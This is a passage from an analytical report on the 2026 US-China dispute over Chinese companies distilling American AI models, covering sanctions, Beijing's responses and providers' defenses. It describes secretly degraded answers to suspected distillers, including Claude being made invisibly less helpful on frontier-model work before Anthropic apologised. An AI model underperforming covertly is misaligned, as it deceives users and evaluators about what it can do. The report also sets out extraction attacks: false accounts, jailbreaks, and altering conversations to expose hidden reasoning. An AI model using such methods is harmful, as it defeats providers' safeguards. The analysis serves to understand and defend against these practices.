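Commerce did add a company connected with one of the six to the Entity List in November. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that a rule published on 25 November listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Six of the seven are part of or affiliated with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over sales of Nvidia chips. The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm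 and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Commerce gave as its reason a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, but did not say that any of them had done so. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would use all legal means to protect its rights. The listing covers Apex, not Alibaba itself.

The Pentagon had already added Alibaba to a list of companies it considers linked to China's military on 8 June, six weeks before Bessent's threat. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon may not sign contracts with companies on this list. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon also may not buy goods or services that they produce.

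The US does not appear to have added any accused company to the Entity List over distillation by early December. Hansen was still calling for such listings in mid-November, and on 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with recommendations headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

Commerce has probably held back partly to preserve the truce with Beijing, which would fit what Reuters' sources said about DeepSeek. Doubts about trade-secret law can't explain the delay, because Commerce can add a company to the Entity List without showing that it took a trade secret. The truce is not the whole explanation, since in November the administration was willing to anger Beijing over chips. Officials may think that restricting chips does more good than punishing distillation, or they may still be gathering evidence.

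### Measures and threats up to early December 2026

| Measure | Date | Target | Legal basis | Was distillation the stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | 8 June | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and others | Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act | No; links to China's military |
| Order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Dated 24 July, published 20 October | DeepSeek and products built on its technology | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | No; data and software security |
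| Sanctions over Linwei Ding | 19 October | Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three linked entities | PAIPA | No; documents taken from Google |
| Rule on computing power abroad | In force 19 November | Companies based in China, Macau and other embargoed countries | Export Control Reform Act | No; evasion of chip restrictions |
| Entity List additions | 25 November | Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and six Megaspeed companies | Export Control Reform Act | No; risk of chip diversion |
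| Entity List designations for distillation | Threatened 22 July, none found | Chinese companies that distill on an industrial scale | Export Control Reform Act | Yes |
| Financial sanctions for distillation | Threatened 21 and 22 July, none found | The same companies | IEEPA or PAIPA | Yes |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Introduced 15 April, not law by mid-November | Foreign companies that extract closed American models | Would be a new law | Yes |

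## How did Beijing respond?

The Chinese government has rejected the distillation charges at every stage. The Foreign Ministry responded in April, when the United States had only made accusations. After Bessent threatened sanctions in July, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gave most of the replies. MOFCOM runs China's export controls and announces much of the country's retaliation in trade disputes, so its warnings are more serious than the Foreign Ministry's.

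### The replies from April to October

China's Foreign Ministry and its embassy in Washington both issued general denials. On 24 April, the day after the White House memo, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless" and told Washington to stop "technological coercion". The state broadcaster CGTN covered the briefing in *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). The embassy said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to Aaj TV's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*.

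MOFCOM issued its first statement on 27 July, after Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable and Bessent had threatened sanctions. *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* called the American threats "a typical form of AI hegemonism". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and describes it there as the first direct government response to the charge against Moonshot. The same day, MOFCOM separately protested against a new 12.5% American tariff on Chinese goods (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026).

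China's Foreign Ministry and Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) both replied on 9 September, the day after the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their advisory. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). MOFCOM's reply was much longer and is the fullest account of Beijing's position. The newsletter Sinocism published it in Chinese with a translation as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The reply did not address the alleged false accounts and jailbreaks, or the agencies' claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

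MOFCOM protested again on 20 October, this time against a US measure already in force. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the measure as an order for federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services "from Chinese companies". The order covers only DeepSeek and products built on its technology, and does not stop agencies from using Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi. MOFCOM's description makes the order sound much broader than it is, perhaps to defend the whole industry or to discourage similar orders against other companies.

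The ministry also objected that day to the sanctions over Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. It said China's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, ABC News reported. In Xinhua's account of the October protest, MOFCOM did not mention distillation, which was not the official reason for either measure.

### "A neutral technical method"

MOFCOM says that developers around the world, including American ones, commonly use distillation, and that Washington has politicized a normal commercial matter. MOFCOM is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies agree. They object to how the Chinese companies allegedly got the text, so the technique's wide use doesn't answer their charge.

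The ministry made a better argument only in September, when it accused some American AI companies of abusing their competitive advantages by putting unfair terms in their user agreements, "such as broad geographic restrictions". The Chinese text calls these *bawang tiaokuan*, literally "overlord clauses", a common name for one-sided contract terms. If the terms are illegitimate, breaking them is less of an offense. The ministry suspects that Washington issued the advisory partly to endorse the terms.

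Anthropic does refuse to sell Claude to Chinese companies, even honest ones willing to pay. But companies can usually choose their customers, and MOFCOM did not cite a law that Anthropic had broken. It also did not say that Anthropic or OpenAI held a "dominant market position", which is the test in China's antitrust law. China itself blocks ChatGPT, so most people there would have trouble using it even if OpenAI allowed them to.

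Besides restricting access by country, Anthropic and OpenAI forbid all customers, including Americans, to train competing models on their models' answers. Even if Anthropic made Claude available in China, Moonshot would still need the company's permission to distill it.

Chinese companies have used similar terms. Alibaba's 2023 license for its first open Qwen models barred users from using the models' output to improve any other large language model. Alibaba has since released most of its open models under more permissive licenses, but in 2023 it evidently did not consider such a ban illegitimate.

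### "Neither a factual nor a legal basis"

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says that the September advisory "provided no evidence". This is partly fair. The agencies named companies, periods and models, but published no account records or training data that an outsider could check.

The claim that the charges have no factual basis is much harder to defend. Anthropic has published counts and described how it traced the accounts, and Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have written papers about training models on GPT-4's answers. MOFCOM could question the companies, but it did not say in its July or September statements that it had, or what they told it.

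In July, the ministry pointed out that Chinese companies release their models very close in time to the leading American ones. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable for Kimi K3, because the company had little time to do so. But the short gap between releases would not have prevented Moonshot from distilling older Claude models over many months.

MOFCOM also said that some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities, which it did not name. That does not rule out distillation, because a model can lead in one area and rely heavily on distillation in another. It can even surpass the model it was distilled from in the same area.

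CSET points out a tension in the July statement. MOFCOM rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both claims can be true, because a Chinese company can distill its own models or another Chinese company's. But if distillation is widespread and acceptable, it is odd to insist that no Chinese company has distilled an American model.

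The September reply is worded more carefully. MOFCOM denied that Chinese companies were carrying out "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, which does not rule out smaller-scale distillation. In the same reply, it complained of threats to punish Chinese companies "over their distillation activities", as though it did not dispute the activities themselves. This may be loose drafting, and it falls well short of an admission.

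The legal part of MOFCOM's argument is stronger. American courts have not yet ruled on distillation, so the ministry has good reason to object when officials call it "theft" as if the question were settled. But "no legal basis" is an overstatement, because opening accounts under false names breaks a contract and may break American fraud and hacking laws.

### Do American companies distill Chinese models?

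In July, MOFCOM made its own accusation: "It is understood that many U.S. AI companies have distilled Chinese models". It did not name a company or a model, or give a source. In September, it said that American companies' own reports on model development disclosed "their extensive distillation of Chinese models", but it did not name a company or cite a specific report.

The official English version of the September claim differs slightly from the Chinese, which is about how much American companies distill. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) says that "some" American companies have disclosed the distillation of "a large number of Chinese models". This claim about the number of models would be harder to support, because the best-known American examples involve only a few Chinese models, mostly DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen family.

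Those examples show that MOFCOM's basic claim is true. In 2025, Microsoft released Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model for mathematics, and said in its documentation that it had trained the model on solutions written by R1. Microsoft had R1 solve more than a million problems eight times each and kept the correct solutions, which came to about 30 billion tokens. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted in February would contain roughly as much text if they averaged 2,000 tokens each. Nvidia also named R1 as a teacher in its 2025 paper on the Llama-Nemotron models. More recently, Thinking Machines reportedly used a Chinese open-weight model to help train its Inkling model.

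Microsoft and Nvidia had permission to train models on R1's output, because R1's license allows anyone to do so. An American company can also run R1 on its own computers without opening an account or agreeing to any further terms.

| | American companies and R1 | Chinese companies and Claude, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| How they got the answers | Ran the published weights, or used another company that hosted them | Used false accounts and resellers |
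| What the developer's terms say about training | DeepSeek allows it | Anthropic forbids it for competing models |
| Did they disclose it? | Yes, in papers and documentation | Mostly no |

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has not accused any American company of using false accounts or breaking a Chinese developer's terms, and no Chinese company seems to have complained of either. The ministry's charge of a double standard would be justified if Washington objected to all distillation, but the US agencies say they object only to distillation without permission.

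China has a reasonable complaint about reciprocity. MOFCOM stresses that companies everywhere can use Chinese open models, and American companies have benefited from them. Chinese companies get no comparable access to Claude or the most capable GPT models. But DeepSeek chose to give R1 away, probably in part to attract developers and build its reputation, and that choice doesn't oblige Anthropic to do the same.

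Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. OpenAI forbids this, so the case is a much closer parallel to what the agencies allege, yet Washington has not threatened xAI with any penalty over it. MOFCOM could have cited the case as evidence of a double standard, but did not mention it in July or September.

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) cited American businesses that oppose sanctions. Nearly 200 startups had asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and MOFCOM said some large multinationals had called distillation a widely used technique. These companies have a direct interest in cheap models. Their appeal is good evidence that sanctions would be costly for Americans, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled Claude.

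### National security and competition

Beijing's broadest argument is that Washington uses national security as an excuse to hold back competitors. In September, MOFCOM said the US government was "tying the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" by having its security agencies issue the advisory. It accused Washington of trying to preserve an American monopoly in computing power and data. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai had already described the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls.

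American officials have given Beijing some support for this view. The agencies list lost "technological leadership" among the harms, which is as much a commercial concern as a military one. Chen and Li quote Bessent as telling an American audience that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, asked Congress in June to penalize them.

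Chen and Li attribute the American position to anxiety about the popularity of Chinese models. They cite figures from the aggregator OpenRouter, where Chinese models had handled more traffic than American ones for 19 weeks in a row by early September. Four of the five most-used models that week were Chinese. OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because many customers of OpenAI and Anthropic buy from them directly. But the figures show that Chinese companies compete seriously for developers who can easily switch models, so American companies have a commercial reason to want their Chinese rivals restrained.

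The security concern could be valid even if there is also a commercial motive. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have published papers on training models on the output of American models, though mostly old or small ones. In the DeepSeek order, the Department of Homeland Security relied on a different concern, that Beijing could get access to what American officials type into DeepSeek's apps. MOFCOM called the order "a typical act of overstretching the concept of national security", but in Xinhua's report it did not specifically address DeepSeek's servers or Chinese law. It said only that Chinese AI companies provide safe services and obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

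MOFCOM often accuses the US of "overstretching national security". It did so in September 2025, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, about companies in fields such as semiconductors, biotechnology and aerospace. Its use of the phrase in October is therefore little evidence of what Beijing thinks of the DeepSeek order in particular.

China also restricts trade on security grounds. In June, it cited national security when it stopped exports of some goods to ten American companies, and it barred government bodies from buying the products of 46 American companies. The second measure resembles the DeepSeek order, since both limit what a government's own agencies may buy.

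### Threats and countermeasures

Beijing's threats have been conditional and vague. In July, MOFCOM promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused "substantive harm to China's interests". In September, it said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese AI companies under the pretext of cracking down on distillation. In October, it again promised all necessary measures but, as ABC News noted, did not specify them.

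Other disputes in 2026 give a better idea of what Beijing might do. On 8 June, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of companies linked to China's military. Two weeks later, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies. The same day, the Finance Ministry barred government purchases from 46 companies. At a press conference on 25 June, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the export ban was a response to the Pentagon's list and that the ten companies were all "military-related enterprises".

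NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) lists the ten, which include the drone makers Red Cat and Teal Drones, the vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. MOFCOM also forbade anyone abroad to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to any of the ten. But it let Chinese exporters apply for exceptions where the goods were "genuinely necessary". And many of the 46 companies are defense contractors that presumably sold little to the Chinese government anyway.

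Beijing acted faster in August. The Federal Communications Commission had restricted Chinese drones, routers and other equipment over several months, and on 31 July the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labor list. On 5 August, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responded with measures it called "restrained". *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Countermeasures Against the U.S. Federal Communications Commission* announced tighter controls on exports of drones and drone parts to the US, a security investigation into imported office equipment, penalties for seven American organizations, and the suspension of some factory inspections by American certification bodies.

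| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Pentagon lists Alibaba and others, 8 June | Export ban on ten companies and procurement ban on 46, 22 June |
| Bessent threatens sanctions over distillation, 21 and 22 July | MOFCOM statement, 27 July |
| Communications restrictions, and a forced-labor listing on 31 July | Drone export controls and other measures, 5 August |
| Advisory on distillation, 8 September | Statements by both ministries, 9 September |
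| Sanctions over Linwei Ding, 19 October, and publication of the DeepSeek order, 20 October | MOFCOM protest, 20 October |

In these cases, Beijing retaliated only after Washington had imposed a measure, and responded to accusations and threats with statements. It does not appear to have taken any countermeasure explicitly over distillation by early December. That is consistent with MOFCOM's September warning, because the US had not imposed a penalty explicitly for distillation either.

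Beijing's response to the October measures fits the pattern less well. Washington had imposed real penalties on Chinese AI companies, yet China does not seem to have announced any retaliation. Beijing may have considered the penalties too small to retaliate over, since federal agencies were not important customers for DeepSeek, or it may have wanted to protect the talks that the two presidents were about to continue.

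That month, MOFCOM added 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar energy to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. The mix of industries makes this look like a change in general export policy rather than a response to the DeepSeek order.

If the US sanctions Moonshot or another company for distillation, Beijing will have few ways to retaliate against the American companies that complained, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. China would probably have to target other companies, as it did in June, when it retaliated against drone makers and mining companies after the Pentagon listed Alibaba.

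### What Trump and Xi discussed

The US twice made its accusations shortly before a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, and both summits went ahead. Kratsios sent his memo three weeks before the mid-May summit in Beijing, and the agencies published their advisory about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

At a summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Four days after the summit began, the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, was still attacking the American charges in *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), so the agreement had evidently not settled the dispute over distillation.

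In its September reply, MOFCOM referred to the planned talks and said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the US. It threatened countermeasures in the same passage. Before Xi arrived in Washington, The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) listed the copying of American models among the disputes between the two sides.

Bessent was both a leading accuser and a leading negotiator. On 8 September, the day of the advisory, he said in Texas that "the Chinese distill our models". On 20 September, he met Chinese officials led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The negotiators kept export controls on chips out of that discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

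A few days later, MOFCOM said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue would have been a natural place to raise distillation, since MOFCOM and Bessent's Treasury were the main parties arguing over sanctions, but the ministry's summary mentions AI only in general terms, alongside tariffs and new councils on trade and investment.

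During Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September, he and Trump agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says the next round would be in November and cover AI's risks and benefits. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts considered the new working groups useful for keeping disputes from escalating.

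Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they should have no illusions about their differences. It is unclear whether the November round took place as planned.

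Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for the third time that year. Xi called for cooperation on AI's security risks and on keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In an interview afterwards, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

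Neither Xinhua's report on the September agreement nor Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen mention distillation. The presidents or their negotiators may have discussed it privately, but there is no public sign of an agreement on it or a joint plan to discuss it. Safety is an easier subject for the two governments because both can present it as a shared problem. Any compromise on distillation would require Beijing to restrain its own companies or Washington to withdraw a public threat.

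Both governments also had a trade truce to protect, which runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would have to decide whether to extend the truce.

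## Can American AI companies prevent it themselves?

The US had not penalized any company explicitly for distillation by early December 2026, so American AI companies have mostly had to protect their own models. They can turn customers away, watch for suspicious use, and withhold the text that distillers want most. These measures also cause some trouble for honest customers, whom providers often can't tell apart from distillers.

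### Checking customers and watching what they do

The most basic defense is to verify customers' identities. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring organizations to provide a government-issued ID to use some of its most advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, which makes it slower to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic now requires ID from some users too, but has said only that this applies "for a few use cases", according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. In February, Anthropic said it had also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

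An ID check shows who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. Resellers recruit real people to pass such checks, so a provider also has to look at how each account is used.

A single request rarely reveals distillation, because an analyst and a distiller might send the same prompt asking for a careful data analysis. Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend similar checks in the September advisory. According to SecureWorld, they tell providers to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately rather than gradually, and groups of accounts that behave alike.

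*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports error rates for a detector of misuse in general. Right after responding, Claude assesses whether the request may be harmful, what the harm is and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the conversation is already in the computer's memory. With Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Distillation is probably harder to catch this way, because each conversation can be harmless on its own.

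### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also withhold a model's chain of thought, which teaches a student model more than the final answer does. OpenAI has done this since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and shows customers a summary instead. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries in 2025. Some developers complained because they had used the reasoning to debug their software. Google says its protection worked against the extraction campaign it reported in February 2026.

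Anthropic has tested how much a distiller loses when it gets only summaries of a model's reasoning, Xu (许, 2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 402 of the 500 real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified (80.4%), while one trained on summarized reasoning solved 359 (71.8%).

This is a substantial loss, but the second student could still program well. How much of that ability came from Claude depends on the student's score before training, which Xu does not give. If it started at 70%, the summaries barely helped, but if it started at 50%, they provided most of the benefit of the full reasoning.

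### What Anthropic announced in October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by "around 90 to 99 percent", though Anthropic calls the evidence early. Xu describes three layers of defense.

The first layer protects Claude's reasoning. Software that uses Claude through the API receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with the next message, so that Claude can continue from it. Distillers had been altering other parts of the conversation to get Claude to reveal the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that the API now checks whether the earlier messages, instructions and tools have changed since Claude produced the reasoning. If they have, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this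 option, discards the reasoning and continues.

This applies to every API account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other recent models. Anthropic started with new accounts because it had seen the most distillation there. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, which makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account.

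The second layer is a classifier, a program that sorts requests and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. According to Xu, it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases, close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. It works in two stages, a design Anthropic has also described for its classifiers against harmful requests. A program that takes little computing power screens everything, and a slower, more accurate one examines only what the first flags. More false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anyone by itself.

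The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning get stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

Preventing distillation also burdens honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or change the available tools midway, and these programs can fail until developers adapt them. Anthropic offers replacements for both functions, but they are still in beta. Developers who let the API discard Claude's earlier reasoning may pay for significantly more output, because Claude has to continue without it. A few customers will also pay for requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

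The reduction of 90 to 99% covers only the models' reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower than before, which is the same reduction. Distillers can still collect the final answers, code and records of tool use, which Anthropic has to deliver to any paying customer. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect.

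The remaining 1 to 10% could still be useful, since the s1 experiment needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples. Training an agent takes far more text, so losing the rest would probably hinder agentic work the most, and that is what the accused companies have recently wanted from Claude.

Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which Xu puts at trillions of tokens. At $15 per million, each trillion tokens would be worth $15 million, although the tokens a customer sends cost less than those Claude writes. Anthropic acknowledged that most of the industry's incentives favor accepting the traffic, because distillers pay and defenses are expensive. Its willingness to lose the revenue suggests it considers distillation a real threat to its business. It also had an interest in reassuring investors before its share offering.

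### How many flagged accounts belong to distillers?

A detector that classifies nearly every account correctly can still flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 distillers' accounts and 9,990 others, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

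In general, if p is the proportion of accounts that belong to distillers, d the proportion of distillers the detector catches, and f the proportion of other customers it wrongly flags, then

Share of flagged accounts that belong to distillers = p·d / [ p·d + (1 − p)·f ]

The result depends much more on false alarms and on how common distillers are than on how many distillers the detector catches:

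| Assumptions | Distillers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are distillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Detector catches only 78% of distillers | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of others | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| One account in 50 belongs to a distiller | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |

The last row shows why it made sense for Anthropic to start with new accounts. If distillers are more common among new accounts, a smaller share of the accounts flagged by the same detector will belong to honest customers. A provider can also combine several kinds of evidence, such as shared payment details and matching prompts, but this helps less if honest customers who trigger one sign also tend to trigger the others.

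If Anthropic's 0.1% false-alarm rate means that one legitimate request in 1,000 is wrongly blocked, a business that sends a million requests a day could lose up to 1,000 of them. The actual number depends on what the business does. Most companies never send anything that resembles an attempt to extract reasoning, but a company that builds tools for inspecting AI models might do so all day.

### Secretly altered answers

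The most contested recommendation in the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is that providers alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. SecureWorld lists three ways to do this: reasoning less deeply, reaching a correct answer by a different route, and varying the style. Only the first necessarily makes the answer worse. The other two are meant to make the text less consistent as training data.

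The NSA, CISA and the FBI want secrecy because a distiller who learned of the change could move to another account or provider. But they also write that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". If so, the companies the agencies most want to deceive are more likely to notice the change than ordinary customers without such systems.

The Next Web objects that a government body is advising companies to quietly degrade service for people without proof that they did anything wrong. It points out that with every false alarm, an ordinary customer gets worse answers and has no way to know it. In the example above, ten of every eleven customers who got altered answers would be innocent.

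The agencies recommend degrading answers only for "high-confidence" malicious requests, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026). A flag that is right 9% of the time doesn't meet that standard. But high confidence is hard to reach when distillers are rare. For 99% of the flagged accounts to belong to distillers, the detector in the example could wrongly flag only about one honest customer in 100,000.

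Secrecy also makes the detector harder to improve. Customers flagged by mistake can complain if they get an error message, and the provider may then discover the mistake. If they get slightly worse answers instead, they will probably blame the model, and the provider could keep making the same mistake.

Researchers and evaluators are at particular risk because their work looks like distillation. Someone testing a model may open a new account and immediately send thousands of similar questions, many of them about reasoning. If the provider secretly makes the model reason less deeply, the evaluator will publish a score that is too low. This could be dangerous in a safety test, because the evaluator might conclude that the model lacks a harmful ability that other customers can use. The agencies say that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. To do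 that, a provider must know who they are, and an established institute is easier to identify than a graduate student with an ordinary account.

Large customers face a similar problem. A bank that processes a million documents with one prompt produces heavy, repetitive traffic. It can protect itself by agreeing with the provider in advance on how it will use the model, but smaller businesses may not have that option. SecureWorld notes that, with the advice now public, honest heavy users may wonder whether the answers they get are worse than they should be.

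Anthropic had already tried something similar and apologized for it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the technical document for Fable 5, which disclosed that Claude would be less effective at helping people build frontier models. Users would not see when this happened. The safeguard targeted model development in general, not distillation specifically, but Anthropic's reasons resembled the agencies'. In the apology that Willison quoted a day later, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it. It called choosing an invisible one "the wrong tradeoff". WinBuzzer (2026) reported that flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

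That was three months before the advisory. The measures Anthropic announced in October are mostly visible to the customer. The API either returns an error or shows which reasoning it discarded, and the classifier blocks requests instead of giving worse answers without notice.

### Text that is harder to learn from

Some researchers are trying to alter a model's text so that people can still use it but student models learn less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues do this by changing how the teacher model picks each token. If t(k) is the probability the teacher gives to token k, their method picks the token with a probability proportional to

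exp[ log t(k) / τ + λ · Δ(k) ]

Here τ is the temperature, and Δ(k) estimates how much training on that token would increase a student's errors on a chosen task. The weight λ sets how much Δ(k) counts, so at λ = 0 the teacher generates text normally.

Suppose the temperature is 1, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.4, and the second score, multiplied by λ, is 0.7 higher for "thus". The teacher now picks "thus" about 57% of the time, which a reader hardly notices. A nonsensical token with a probability of one in a million would still be extremely unlikely with the same bonus, so the teacher's answer usually stays intact.

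In the team's tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered text did much worse than students trained on normal text from a teacher of similar accuracy. But raising λ also causes the teacher to make more mistakes, which affects every customer who receives the altered text. The provider must also run a stand-in for the unknown student model while the teacher generates text, which takes extra computing power. The provider could use the method only on suspected distillers, but it would then depend on the same imperfect detectors as before.

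Ding, Cui and colleagues took a gentler approach in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025). They removed the model's remarks to itself and reordered its intermediate conclusions, while keeping the reasoning understandable to people. A 32-billion-parameter student model trained on the rewritten text scored 46.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 54.2% for one trained on the original. The rewritten text gives both customers and distillers more information than a short summary would.

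Watermarks can help to prove distillation afterwards, though they don't stop it. Google has used one, SynthID, in its Gemini app. In a test on nearly 20 million answers, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, so watermarking seems to make little difference to customers. But the protection is limited. Pan, Liu and colleagues found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) that a determined developer could remove the watermark a student model had inherited and keep what the model had learned, so watermarks are most likely to catch developers who don't look for them.

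An investigator can also look for patterns from a teacher model's writing in a student model's output. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues tested this in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), using tasks such as summarizing and answering questions. Shared phrases didn't reliably identify the teacher, but students picked up their teachers' preferred sequences of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The test chooses from a fixed list of possible teachers, so it is better at comparing candidates than at establishing that any of them was the source.

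### Sharing information between companies

A distiller can spread its requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Companies can respond by sharing technical signs of misuse. For example, if Anthropic bans a network of accounts, the accounts' internet addresses and payment details may help OpenAI find the same network among its own customers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The forum wrote its *Issue Brief* (2026) to raise awareness of unauthorized distillation without discouraging authorized uses, such as adapting a model for the life sciences.

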